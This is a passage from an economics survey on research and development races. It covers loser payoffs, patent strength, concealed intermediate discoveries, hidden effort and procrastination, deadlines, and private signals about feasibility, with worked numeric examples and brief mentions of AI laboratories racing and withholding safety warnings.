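A larger group makes an existing inefficiency worse but doesn't change whether the outcome is efficient. If each loser gains 0.2 and the total stays at 1, the winner keeps 0.8 when there are two researchers and 0.4 when there are four. The stopping belief rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so four researchers would never start.

In this example, harming the losers does much less damage than rewarding them. Harming them leads to extra work at the end, when that work is almost worth doing, whereas rewarding them leads to free-riding, which slows the project while it is still promising. The comparison depends on assuming that nobody can work faster than full effort.

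### When researchers can hurry

Wu's condition also depends on every unit of effort costing the same. In Lee and Wilde's race, where faster work costs disproportionately more, the losers get nothing and keep their other opportunities, so losing is neutral in Wu's sense. Yet the two racers in that example worked at 0.70, more than the 0.27 the planner would choose.

The difference arises because researchers lose their place in the race when a rival succeeds. With constant costs, as in the public race, this loss does not distort effort, but with rising costs it leads researchers to work too fast.

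If a loser's payoff $\ell$ is added to Lee and Wilde's equations, the racers choose the planner's effort when $\ell=U$, the value of a place in the race. In the two-racer example, the winner then gets 0.635 of the total and the loser 0.365, and both work at 0.27. This leaves the loser as well off as she was just before her rival succeeded, and better off than if she had never raced. If the breakthrough may be impossible, no fixed payment can achieve this, because the value of a place falls as the racers grow less confident that it is possible.

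### What losing does in practice

A mathematician who fails to win a cash prize for a proof usually keeps her job and goes back to her other problems. Losing is close to neutral for her, so Wu's model gives no reason to expect contestants to shirk. They may still put in too little effort, because a proof can benefit many people who contribute nothing to the prize.

The losing teams in Hill and Stein's study of scientific priority races still received a large share of the citations, but they had done the work themselves. Wu's loser receives her payoff even if she was idle, which makes idleness attractive. Credit for finishing second rewards work, so it doesn't encourage free-riding in the same way.

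Losers gain when a success reveals a fact that anyone can use. Keller and colleagues' oil companies are one example. Another is Wu's anglers on an unfamiliar lake, where the first fish caught shows all of them that it is worth staying. In Wu's drug example, by contrast, a company loses income when a competitor brings out a better medicine. For both cases, Wu proposes a contract that changes what the losers receive.

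Most industrial research does some of each. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, tried to separate the two effects in data on 1,985 American companies from 1980 to 2015. They used patent classes to measure how similar two companies' technologies were, and sales by industry to measure how similar their products were. A company tends to benefit when others with similar technology do more research and to suffer when others selling similar products do, but the benefits were larger. Lucking and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar of research yields a return of about 58 per cent to society and 14 per cent to the company that spends it.

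Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, disputes how such estimates count business stealing. They treat sales that move from one firm to another as a transfer, but society loses if the sales move from a firm whose prices are further above its costs to one whose prices are closer to them, because the first firm's output was worth more relative to the resources it used. Using a model fitted to American public companies in 2015, Okumura estimates that the social return is 6.24 times the private one, compared with 2.62 under the older method.

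Okumura's results also depend heavily on what other firms learn from the research. If firms compete by choosing quantities and nothing spills over to others, 97 per cent of research spending by firms with less than 5 per cent of their market would return less to society than it cost. Once the model includes the estimated spillovers, 99.7 per cent of the spending by firms that generate them is worth more to society than it costs. These figures describe the average effect of a little more research on ordinary products. They support the view that companies on the whole do too little research, but a race between two makers of the same drug could easily produce too much.

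Competitors may also harm one another by moving fast. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), AI laboratories share the risk of a catastrophe, and each bears only part of the hazard its own speed adds. Using a related model in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that two firms push a dangerous technology at least as far as a monopolist would, even if each sees immediately when the other stops.

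### Patents and the choice of method

Weaker patents leave more for the losers, so Wu's model implies that they encourage free-riding. This holds only if a firm can stop researching and do something else. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2024) instead studies firms that are always in the race and choose only how to do their research.

Two firms each choose between an established method, which succeeds at a known rate $\lambda_0$, and an innovative one that may be faster or may never work. Neither method has a direct cost. The first success ends the race and yields a total payoff of 1, of which the winner keeps a share $\alpha$ between one half and 1. A higher $\alpha$ represents a stronger patent. Das and Klein give the example of Alzheimer's disease, where researchers can build on a drug known to raise the level of a neurotransmitter or try new ways to attack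 the protein deposits in the brain.

If the two firms are equally good at the innovative method, the strength of the patent makes no difference. Both firms drop the method when it no longer offers the better chance of success, and a cartel maximising their joint profit would have them do the same. Even splitting the prize equally causes no free-riding, because the alternative method is another way of winning it.

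Patent strength matters when one firm is better at the innovative method. Suppose the established method succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The innovative method, if it works, succeeds at a rate of 1 a year for the stronger firm and 0.5 for the weaker. The stronger firm always drops the innovative method when the firms' belief that it works falls to 0.20. A cartel would make the weaker firm drop it earlier, at 0.67, because the weaker firm's failures make both firms more pessimistic and so shorten the time the stronger firm spends on a method it uses better. Under a winner-take-all patent, the weaker firm benefits from discouraging the stronger one, so it continues until the belief falls to 0.33.

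Das and Klein conclude that the breakthrough comes soonest, on average, at an intermediate patent strength of

$$\alpha=\frac{r+\lambda_0}{r+2\lambda_0},$$

which is 0.6 in this example. The weaker firm then drops the innovative method at 0.40, the point at which the two methods give it the same immediate chance of success. But this reasoning ignores the effect of its failures on the stronger firm, and the example does not bear it out. If both firms start with a belief of 75 per cent, the average wait works out at 19.4 months with a winner-take-all patent, 19.2 months when the winner keeps 60 per cent, and 18.7 months with an equal split. The weakest protection is the fastest here, though the differences are small.

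Das and Klein suggest that this mechanism could help explain why research productivity in the drug industry fell between 1990 and 2010, while companies concentrated on riskier areas and a 1995 trade agreement required members of the World Trade Organization to protect drug patents. In the example, though, strong patents delayed success by less than a month, and the fall in productivity could have many other causes. The case for weak patents also disappears if firms can avoid the cost of research by resting, since an equal split then led the two researchers in the running example to almost stop working.

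## Free-riding on a rival's intermediate discovery

Even in a strict winner-take-all race, firms may have a reason to free-ride if the invention comes in steps, as many do. A drug company has to find a promising compound before it can begin trials, and the first company to find one shows its rivals that the project can work. That information is useful to them even though they gain nothing if another company wins the race.

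Dosis and Muthoo study the simplest race of this kind. Two firms must each complete a research stage and then a development stage, and the first to complete both wins a prize $w$, equal to the product's social value. Full effort costs $c$ per period. If the project is feasible, a firm at full effort completes its current stage with probability $q$ in each period; otherwise, neither firm can complete research. The firms see each other's effort and results, do not discount the future, and can stop and restart at any time. When one firm completes research, its rival learns that the project is feasible but still has to do the research itself.

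### From the finish back to the start

The model is easiest to solve backwards. The example here uses $c=1$ and $q=0.1$.

Suppose both firms have reached development. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given period is $q(2-q)$, or 0.19, so this last stage takes 5.3 periods on average. Each firm wins half the time, so its position is worth

$$V_D=\frac{w}{2}-\frac{c}{q(2-q)}.$$

Dosis and Muthoo assume that the prize is at least $2c/q$, which is 20 here, and both firms then work at full effort.

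Now suppose only one firm has reached development. The laggard no longer doubts that the project is feasible, but it has to complete research before the leader completes development. In each period, the chance that the laggard succeeds while the leader fails is $q(1-q)$, so the laggard stays in the race only if

$$q(1-q)\,V_D\ge c .$$

In the example, a laggard that stays in the race catches up 47 per cent of the time and wins half of those races, so its overall chance of winning is 24 per cent. Its expected cost is 7.8 whatever the prize, so chasing the leader is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 32.7.

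A leader whose rival quits expects to work for ten more periods, so its position is worth $w-10$, or 22.7 at a prize of 32.7. If the laggard stays, the leader loses a 24 per cent chance of the prize, worth 7.8, but saves 2.2 because the race ends sooner, so its position is worth 17.2. The laggard gains nothing at this prize, since it spends as much on catching up as it expects to win.

Finally, suppose both firms are still in research and do not know whether the project is feasible. As in the single-stage race, each firm stops when its expected gain no longer covers its cost. But completing research earns a firm the leader's position instead of the prize. If that position is worth $V_A$, the firms stop when their belief that the project is feasible falls to $c/(qV_A)$.

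| Prize | Laggard | Value of being ahead | Value of being behind | Firms give up research at | First-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Quits | 15.0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 32 | Quits | 22.0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 33 | Stays | 17.4 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 40 | Stays | 22.8 | 1.7 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 60 | Stays | 38.0 | 6.5 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

### A smaller prize and more research

A larger prize normally keeps firms in research for longer, but in the table, raising the prize from 32 to 33 has the opposite effect. If the firms start with a belief of 70 per cent, they do up to five periods of research for a prize of 32 but only up to three for a prize of 33, and the chance that the product is ever invented falls from 46 to 33 per cent. If they start at 50 per cent, they do some research for a prize of 32 but none for a prize between 32.7 and 36.4. Dosis and Muthoo suggest that a recession that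 lowers a product's value could therefore lead firms to do more research on it.

Even with very short periods, the leader loses a quarter of the value of its position when the laggard decides to stay. The loss is sudden only because both firms know exactly when a laggard would quit. If the leader were unsure of its rival's costs, the loss would be spread over a range of prizes, and a larger prize might never reduce research.

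### Too much effort after the first discovery, too little before it

Dosis and Muthoo find that effort is never too low once one firm has reached development. If the laggard quits, the leader works alone, as a planner would want. If the laggard stays, it spends money repeating research the leader has already done, which is business stealing, as in the classic patent races. With a prize of 33, the two firms spend 15.5 on average after the first discovery, although the leader could finish alone for 10.

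They also count it as excessive for both firms to work in the same period at any stage, because both might succeed and one success would be wasted. This matters much less, since two firms in development spend 10.5 on average instead of 10, and the difference vanishes as periods get shorter. Dosis and Muthoo add that a planner who discounted the future might want both firms to work.

Effort can also be too low before the first discovery. For a prize below 32.7, the firms give up at the first-best belief. For a larger prize, they give up too soon. Dosis and Muthoo attribute this to free-riding, but that explanation doesn't fit prizes just above the threshold. At a prize of 33, being behind is worth only 0.06, so a firm has almost nothing to gain by waiting for its rival to succeed. It gives up early because it expects that if it succeeds, its rival will keep competing, which makes success less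 valuable.

Free-riding becomes important when the prize is larger. With a prize of 60, a firm gains 6.5 if its rival completes research first. Wu's tests from the previous section then imply that each firm would rather leave the work to the other once the belief falls below about 0.32, and that neither would work below 0.26 even if its rival did nothing. A planner would continue until 0.20. Dosis and Muthoo's formula predicts that the firms slow down only at 0.28, but it counts only the current period's gains and costs. It probably understates the slowdown because it omits what a firm gains by letting its rival run the next experiment.

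### Leaving for good and coming back

Models that assume the project is feasible usually treat a rival's progress as bad news. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm that is behind in the first of two stages may still compete, but only because it could finish that stage first and drive its rival out. Dosis and Muthoo cite 1987 models by Harris and Vickers and by Grossman and Shapiro in which the leader works harder than the laggard. Doraszelski's *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003) is an exception, in which past research makes success more likely and the firm that is behind sometimes works harder to catch up.

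*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) introduced the possibility that a rival's progress can also encourage a firm. A firm whose rival completes the first stage is less likely to win, but it may also conclude that the project is easier than it had feared. Choi sums up this reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" In Hussain's account of the model, the follower speeds up instead of dropping out.

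In Choi's model, firms that leave the race cannot return. Dosis and Muthoo allow them to, which lowers the leader's payoff. Suppose the prize is 33 and one firm has quit. If that firm could not return, a first success would be worth 23 to the remaining firm, which would continue until its belief fell to the first-best level of 0.43. If the other firm can return as soon as research succeeds, the remaining firm expects only 17.4 from a first success and stops at 0.57. A firm also loses less by quitting when it can return, because it can still use its rival's discovery. Choi noted that this might make each firm want the others to go first, but did not include re-entry in the model.

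Dosis and Muthoo's example is the discovery of high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures once thought too high. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported signs of superconductivity in a ceramic at 35 kelvin. At a later conference in New York, another team presented materials that superconducted at around 90 kelvin. Hundreds of scientists then "went on a work rampage", according to an account that Dosis and Muthoo quote.

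Bednorz and Müller's discovery of high-temperature superconductivity shows that one team's success can draw in others, but it is weaker evidence of free-riding. Most physicists had thought superconductivity impossible at such temperatures, so they were probably not waiting for someone else to do the work. Bednorz and Müller also published which compound they had used, so their rivals had a place to start, whereas a laggard in the model learns only that success is possible.

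### Concealing an intermediate discovery

The models so far assume that rivals learn of an intermediate discovery immediately. A firm that could hide one would want to do so if the news would bring its rival back into the race, and to announce it if the news would make the rival quit. Dosis and Muthoo expect firms to announce discoveries for low-value products and hide them for high-value ones. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, similarly finds that a firm gains by revealing its breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one.

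*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) studies a two-stage race in which the first stage may be impossible and firms that quit cannot return. A firm that announces a first-stage solution collects a reward for it but lets its rival start on the second stage. In equilibrium, firms announce early solutions and conceal late ones, because by then a rival that has heard no announcement will soon quit.

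In their main example, a feasible first stage takes a firm one year on average, research costs 0.8 a year, the two rewards are 1 and 0.2, and firms initially believe there is an 80 per cent chance that the first stage is feasible. Firms announce solutions found in the first five weeks, conceal those found later, and give up after three and a half months. Together they do at most 7.1 months of research, whereas a single firm would do 8.3. The chance of solving the first stage is therefore 36 per cent with two firms and 40 per cent with one. Each firm stops early because its rival may already have a hidden solution, which would halve the reward for finding one. If research costs only 0.2 a year, two firms do slightly more research than one, because they can no longer infer from a rival's silence that it has failed and so they lose hope more slowly.

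Concealment can also slow a race in which everyone knows that success is possible. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) model two firms that choose between developing a product with an existing method and first searching for a faster one. They compare this choice to the development of COVID-19 vaccines, in which some companies used established viral vectors while others worked on messenger RNA. In the model, neither firm can see whether its rival has found the faster method. A firm that finds it can either patent it and charge its rival for a licence, or keep it secret.

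Suppose that, on average, the old method takes a year, finding the new one takes six months, and development with it then takes two more. If a firm patents the new method, its rival learns of the discovery and stops searching. Without a licence, the rival would return to the old method and still win one time in seven, so it will accept a licence only if the fee leaves it at least that expected share of the prize. If the firm keeps its discovery secret, the rival goes on searching for a method that the firm already has, and wins only one time in eight. When costs are small relative to the prize, the firm can therefore expect about 86 per cent of the prize from patenting and 87.5 per cent from secrecy.

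A licence also shortens the race, and the saving in running costs matters more when the prize is small. In this example, firms share the new method only if the prize is less than about 6.8 times what a lone firm would expect to spend using the old method. Above that, they conceal it, and the product takes 4.75 months on average instead of 4. Kim and Poggi conclude that very large prizes can slow innovation.

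The result depends on the prior-use defence, a patent rule that lets a rival keep using the method if it had already found it independently. If this defence succeeds less than 80 per cent of the time in the example, the firms share the method however large the prize is. *Protecting intermediate innovations when ideas are scarce* shows that secrecy can be better for society when the final product is costly to develop and many firms have the idea needed to finish it, because a published patent would lead them to duplicate one another's work.

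### How rivals respond to the news

These models predict that news of a rival's progress can either discourage a firm or spur it on. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* finds both effects in data on drug trials. Firms invested less in a therapeutic area after a strong rival announced the start of an early-phase trial there, and more after a weak rival did. This is plausibly because a strong rival is hard to catch, while a weak rival's progress mainly suggests that the project is feasible. But starting an early trial does not prove that a drug works, so this is only a rough test of the theory.

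*Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) presents a model in which announcing a patent application deters a follower working on something different but encourages one whose project is so similar that the leader's success makes its own more likely. It also finds fewer such announcements in American companies' press releases in industries where firms' projects are more alike. This evidence is indirect, because the paper infers similarity from the firms' products and does not observe how rivals responded.

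Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, applies similar reasoning to AI laboratories that publish evidence that one of their models is dangerous. Such a warning suggests that the laboratory is ahead, so a rival that could still catch up may speed up its research. If the lead were too large to overcome, the warning would discourage the rival instead. In Ding's model, the laboratories furthest ahead lose most when rivals speed up, so they withhold warnings more often.

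## Hidden effort and procrastination

Firms in those two-stage races can conceal a discovery, and effort is even easier to conceal. Co-authors in different cities see each other's results but not the hours each puts in, and drug companies know little about their rivals' daily spending. This secrecy changes nothing in Reinganum's race, where everybody knows the hazard rate. It matters when the breakthrough may be impossible, because researchers then learn from one another's failures, and how much they learn depends on how hard they think the others have tried.

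### What a secret shirker knows

In the running example, two researchers start with a 50 per cent belief that the breakthrough is possible and plan to work at full effort. Suppose that one of them secretly rests for the first three months and nobody has succeeded by then. Her colleague, who assumes that both have been working, now puts the chance at 38 per cent. The shirker knows that only one person has been trying, so she puts it at 44 per cent and has more reason to work from then on than if she had followed the plan. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) point out in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* that this makes secret shirking correct itself.

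If she had rested openly, both would now put the probability at 44 per cent, and her colleague would be more willing to work than under the original plan. She would benefit from his extra work on a project with a shared reward, but in a race it would make him more likely to beat her.

### Sharing the reward equally

*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies a team project in which a breakthrough by anyone ends the project and benefits every member equally. Each member bears the cost of her own effort and cannot see anyone else's. This is the opposite extreme from a winner-take-all race, and it corresponds to an equal split between winner and losers in Wu's model.

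Let $b$ be each member's benefit and $k$ the effort of each of her $N-1$ colleagues. Suppose she thinks of putting off a small piece of work for a moment. The work has an expected net gain of $\lambda pb-c$ per unit, and postponing it costs her the interest on that gain. In the meantime, however, a colleague may succeed, which happens at the rate $(N-1)\lambda kp$. She then receives $b$ anyway and saves the cost $c$. She is indifferent between working now and working later if

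$$r(\lambda pb-c)=(N-1)\lambda kp\,c,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad k=\frac{r}{N-1}\left(\frac{b}{c}-\frac{1}{\lambda p}\right).$$

A researcher would put off her own work if her colleagues worked faster than a certain pace, and would do it at once if they worked slower. A team whose members all behave alike must therefore work at exactly that pace.

In the running example, the two researchers split a total gain of 1, so $b$ is 0.5. At a belief of 50 per cent, each works at 5 per cent of full effort, although a planner would have both work at full effort. In the formula, effort is also proportional to the discount rate. Only impatience keeps these researchers from waiting for each other, so a more patient team works more slowly.

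A researcher's work today and a colleague's work tomorrow are substitutes. If the colleague will work hard next month, a success this month only brings forward a result that would probably have come soon anyway. Hu and Zou (2025), in *Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models*, express this as a recursion. The value of succeeding now equals one period's gain plus the value of succeeding later multiplied by the chance that nobody succeeds in between. The more work others plan to do, the smaller that chance and the less an early success is worth.

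### Why the work dwindles but never stops

As failures accumulate, the net gain $\lambda pb-c$ shrinks, and so does the interest lost by waiting. Colleagues must then also work less, or everyone would prefer to wait. Effort would reach zero only if the belief fell to $c/(\lambda b)$, which is 0.40 in the example. The team never reaches that point, because the belief falls more slowly the less they work. Bonatti and Hörner find that collaboration keeps dwindling but never stops while the project has not succeeded.

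A lone researcher with a gain of 0.5 would also give up at a belief of 0.40. The pair therefore does the same total work as she would and has the same 16.7 per cent chance of ever succeeding. She would finish within five months, whereas the pair, if it succeeds at all, takes 3.3 years on average. This delay is procrastination in Bonatti and Hörner's sense, and it comes on top of the shortfall in total work. The first-best would give the pair a 37.5 per cent chance of success within eight months. As with visible effort, there is also an equilibrium in which one researcher does all the work and the other does none.

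### Larger teams take longer

Bonatti and Hörner also show that the delay before a success grows with team size, because the indifference condition fixes the combined effort of a researcher's colleagues, however many there are. The whole team's effort is $N/(N-1)$ times that amount, so it falls from twice that amount for a pair to 1.11 times for a team of ten.

Each member's gain is 0.5 for every team size in the table, so a larger team has more to gain in total. Every team has the same 16.7 per cent chance of eventual success.

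| Researchers | Effort of each at the start | Combined effort at the start | Average wait, if success comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 months |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3 years |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 6.0 years |

Most of the damage occurs when the second person joins, because a researcher working alone has nobody to wait for. If the team had to divide a fixed payoff of 1, adding a third member would make things worse still. Each member would gain a third and would work only if her belief were at least 0.6, so the project would never start.

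These calculations treat time as continuous and assume a constant marginal cost of effort. Hu and Zou change both assumptions. In their model, researchers divide each period between a safe job and a shared project, and each additional hour on the project within a period adds less to the chance of success. Effort is still hidden, and a success benefits everyone equally. They prove that the game has only one equilibrium, in which all researchers behave alike. The lopsided arrangement is no longer an equilibrium because a researcher's marginal gain from working depends on the team's total effort, so identical researchers must choose the same amount.

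Free-riding and procrastination persist after the change. The team's belief sinks towards the level at which one person working alone would lose interest, which is $N$ times as high as the level a planner would aim for, and the team is no more likely to succeed eventually than one person. Ten researchers together work more slowly at first than one would alone, but later they work faster, because they have done less, learned less and so remain more hopeful.

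In Hu and Zou's model, effort never stops, even when a planner sets it, because the first minutes of work in a period are always the most productive. Tapering effort is therefore not by itself a sign of free-riding. The clearest evidence of free-riding comes from the case where everybody knows the breakthrough is possible. Hu and Zou prove that the team's total effort then falls with every additional member, provided a lone researcher would not already work full-time. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, a success that doubles each researcher's income and $\lambda=1.5$, their formula puts the chance of success in each period at 70 per cent for one researcher, 63 per cent for a team of two and 57 per cent for a team of ten.

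### Why watching colleagues can make matters worse

Making everyone's hours visible to curb free-riding can backfire on a shared project with an uncertain outcome. If colleagues see a researcher resting, they stay hopeful about the project and do more of the work, which gives her a reason to rest. Resting in secret does not have this effect. Hörner and Skrzypacz conclude that in the symmetric equilibrium, researchers work more when effort is hidden than when it is visible.

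The difference is large in the running example with an equal split.

| Belief | Effort of each if hidden | Effort of each if visible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 45% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 42% | 1.2% | 0.02% |

With hidden effort, the pair has a 16 per cent chance of a breakthrough within ten years, compared with less than 4 per cent when each can see the other's effort. The project's total value is 0.070 when effort is hidden and 0.019 when it is visible, both far below the 0.158 that the two could achieve together.

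This comparison assumes that researchers respond to visible effort only by revising their beliefs. Colleagues who can see that a researcher is shirking can also punish her, for example by making her do all of the remaining work, and such threats might well reverse the result. Bonatti and Hörner claim only that better monitoring does not necessarily help.

The argument also assumes that researchers become less confident when no news arrives. On some projects the only possible news is a failure, such as a serious side effect of a drug that doctors already prescribe, so each month without news makes everyone more confident. If a researcher openly shirks on such a project, colleagues are less confident than they would have been and do less, which hurts the shirker. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2017) analyses this case for researchers who share information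 but no prize. When effort is hidden, they choose at random when to start experimenting and end up with different beliefs about the same project. Making effort visible helps them coordinate, and everyone gains.

### What a deadline buys

If a project closes tonight, nobody can leave today's work to a colleague's later effort, so each researcher works as long as her own expected gain justifies the effort. Bonatti and Hörner show that deadlines reduce free-riding on a shared project for this reason. The table applies three deadlines to the running example with an equal split and hidden effort.

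| Deadline | What both researchers do | Chance of a breakthrough | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven and a half weeks | Full effort throughout | 12.6% | 0.0712 |
| One year | 4 to 5% effort for ten and a half months, then full effort | 13.5% | 0.0709 |
| None | 5% effort, dwindling towards zero | 16.7% | 0.0705 |

Seven and a half weeks is the longest deadline that keeps both at full effort from the first day. With a one-year deadline, they barely work until the last six weeks and then rush.

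The short deadline hardly raises the total value. In all three rows, each researcher is initially indifferent between working and postponing, which requires the same discounted chance of success. The deadline saves only some of the effort that the pair would waste on an impossible project. It matters much more to outsiders who need the result soon, because without a deadline the pair would take 4.7 years to reach the same 12.6 per cent chance of success.

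The deadline also ends a project that is still worth pursuing. After seven and a half weeks of failure, the belief that the project can succeed is 43 per cent, and each researcher would gain by carrying on alone. Someone must therefore have the power to close the project when both researchers would rather continue. If they expect an extension, the deadline no longer discourages procrastination.

Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, identify another problem that arises when researchers can hide their successes as well as their effort. In their model, two partners share a project they know is feasible. Each success adds to the project's value, though the first adds the most, and either partner can complete the project at any time. Far from the deadline, they work little and complete the project as soon as one of them succeeds. Close to the deadline, a partner who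 has not yet succeeded works as hard as she can. A partner who has succeeded stops working but keeps quiet, because the news would make the other stop too. The finished work therefore goes unused until the deadline.

Campbell and colleagues find that one finite deadline is best for the partners, who do better under it if their successes are private than if they are public. Each has a reason to succeed first, because they may then profit from the other's hard work. If the deadline is too short, the delay can outweigh this benefit. However, Weinschenk (2016), in *Procrastination in teams and contract design*, gives conditions under which deadlines do not benefit a team at all.

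### Secrecy in a winner-take-all race

In a race, a researcher who puts her work off risks more than a late reward. Let the winner gain $w$ and each loser $\ell$, as in the tests of the loser's payoff. With hidden effort, a researcher prefers to work now rather than a moment later if

$$r(\lambda pw-c)+(N-1)\lambda kp\,\bigl[\lambda(w-\ell)-c\bigr]>0 .$$

The first term is again the interest on a postponed gain. The second accounts for the possibility that a rival succeeds in the meantime. The rival's success proves that the breakthrough was possible, so the postponed unit of work would have had a chance $\lambda$ of succeeding first and raising her payoff from $\ell$ to $w$. But she also saves the cost $c$ of that work.

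When the reward is shared equally, $w-\ell$ is zero and the second term is negative, so the team procrastinates. In a winner-take-all race, $\ell$ is zero and both terms are positive for as long as a researcher working alone would want to continue, so nobody has a reason to wait. Both racers in the running example work at full effort until the belief falls to 0.20, as they do when they can see each other's effort.

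Wu proves the general result that, when researchers cannot see each other's effort, the first-best is an equilibrium if and only if losing is neutral, and it is then the only equilibrium. The condition is the same when effort is visible. The proof shows that a researcher who knows her rivals are doing less than the first-best is more hopeful at any given date than she would otherwise be, and so has even more reason to work. Full effort is therefore her best plan up to the planner's stopping date, whatever the others do. Hiding effort does not by itself cause underinvestment in a race, even if the breakthrough may be impossible, but a prize below the social value still does.

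Between the two extremes, hidden effort prevents the early slowdown, but researchers still stop too soon. Suppose the winner gains 0.8 and the loser 0.2. When effort is visible, both researchers slow down sharply once the belief falls to 0.33. When it is hidden, the second term in the condition is positive, so they work at full effort until the belief reaches 0.25 and then stop, short of the first-best stopping belief of 0.20. The total value rises from 0.147 to 0.154. In this example, procrastination begins only if the winner's gain exceeds the loser's by less than 0.2, the expected cost of a success on a feasible project.

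Hidden and visible effort are equivalent in a pure race only if every unit of effort costs the same. If faster work costs disproportionately more, racers adjust their pace to their beliefs. A researcher who works hard in public and fails makes her rivals more pessimistic, so they slow down and her chance of winning improves. This gives her a reason to work harder when rivals can see her effort. Visible effort should therefore increase spending in a race where there is already too much of it, whereas on a shared project it makes people do less.

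## Hidden failures and private information about feasibility

The researchers in the last section hide their effort, but they all start with the same opinion of the project. Real laboratories have often run their own experiments before a race begins, and they keep the results secret. A firm can then learn from its rivals' decisions, because firms with encouraging results usually persist longer.

### A private trial before the race

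Moscarini and Squintani study a race in which two firms pay a running cost $c$ until one of them wins the prize $w$ or both give up. The firms have the same unknown hazard rate $\lambda$, which may be close to zero. Each firm receives a private signal about $\lambda$ before it starts. After that, it sees only whether its rival is still in the race. A firm that quits cannot return.

The signal works like a small trial that succeeds at the same unknown rate $\lambda$, and the firm observes how long the success takes. A quick success suggests a high $\lambda$. Suppose that before the trials both firms expect $\lambda$ to be 1 a year on average, with low values likelier than high ones. If the trials then take $u_1$ and $u_2$ years, and the firms have since put in a total of $A_t$ years of work without a breakthrough, someone who knew all this would estimate $\lambda$ at

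$$\frac{3}{1+u_1+u_2+A_t}.$$

Each successful trial adds one to the numerator, and each year of work adds one to the denominator. A planner who knows both results keeps both firms working until the estimate falls to $c/w$. With a prize of 1 and a cost of 0.5 a year, that level is 0.5.

A firm does not know its rival's result, but it knows that a firm with a quicker trial stays in the race longer. So if the rival is still racing on the day the firm plans to quit, the rival's trial must have been at least as quick as the firm's own. In equilibrium, each firm takes this into account and quits when its estimate of $\lambda$ falls to $c/w$. The table applies this rule to three pairs of trials.

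| Firm 1's trial | Firm 2's trial | Planner stops both after | Firm 1 quits after | Firm 2 quits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 6.0 months | 13.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 12.0 months | 13.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 24 months | 3 months | 16.5 months | 13.3 months | 19.7 months |

### The survivor's curse

When both trials took 24 months, each firm overestimates its rival's result, and both stay in the race more than twice as long as they should.

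A firm whose trial took 12 months plans to stay in the race for 21 months if its rival also stays. The rival quits after 13 months. Until then, the firm knew only that the rival's trial took two years or less. Now it learns that the trial took the full two years, and its estimate of $\lambda$ drops from 0.60 to 0.48. It quits too and wishes it had left earlier, which Moscarini and Squintani call the survivor's curse. If the firm's own trial took only 3 months, the same news lowers its estimate to 0.55, and it carries on alone. In that case, the rival would have stayed longer had it known the firm's result.

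This inference is reversed in a war of attrition, a contest won by the last to stay, where a rival's persistence suggests that a player will lose. In the research race, each firm's luck is independent, so a rival's persistence suggests that the project is good without making the firm's own success less likely.

When firms share all their information, those with different costs quit at different dates. With private signals, they may quit almost together even if their costs and prizes differ a good deal, and Moscarini and Squintani suggest using this as a test for private information. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, mention a case that fits this pattern. Sony and a joint venture of Canon and Toshiba were the main competitors in developing a new kind of television screen. Sony publicly gave up in 2009, and other firms soon followed. But bad news that reached all the firms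 at once, such as a fall in the price of ordinary flat screens, would have the same effect.

### When secrecy means too little research

The planner in this model values the breakthrough at exactly the prize, so the usual reason for underinvestment is absent, and neither firm free-rides. If the firms shared their signals, they would voluntarily follow the planner's plan.

With secret signals, the firms do too much work when their trials had similar results, as in the first two rows of the table. When the results differ widely, the pessimist leaves too soon because it never learns what the optimist knows. The optimist learns the pessimist's result and does exactly the work the pessimist left undone. In the last row, the firms do a total of 33 months of work, as the planner would want, but one does the last part alone. The breakthrough is as likely as under the planner but may come later.

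In a 2007 draft of the paper, Moscarini and Squintani find that firms on average spend too little, in discounted terms, if the project is promising enough and the discount rate is high enough. Firms spend too much if the planner is patient or the project is unpromising.

The effect on total value can be quite different from this effect on spending. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, postponing the work in the last row reduces the project's value by less than a thousandth, because the delay is short and the work was barely worth doing. When both trials took two years, the extra work halves the project's value, from 0.039 to 0.019, so in this example persisting too long does more harm than postponing work.

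Secrecy can also stop a worthwhile project. A firm whose trial took more than 3.8 years never enters the race. Its rival takes this absence as such bad news that it gives up at once, even if its own trial succeeded within a month. If the absent firm's trial took four years, a planner who saw both results would have both firms work for five or six months. With these numbers, about one race in sixty is abandoned this way at the outset.

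### Why the better-informed firm may win less often

Awaya and Krishna use a similar race to ask why so many innovations come from new companies. An established firm and a startup have the same costs, prize and ability, but the established firm has better information about whether the innovation is feasible. Each firm sees when the other quits, which is realistic for drug companies because they have to register their trials.

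In the running example, suppose each firm first runs a private test of feasibility, and the established firm's test is right 75 per cent of the time and the startup's 60 per cent. Awaya and Krishna's equilibrium is then as follows.

| Established firm's test | Startup's test | Established firm quits after | Startup quits after | Planner stops both after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
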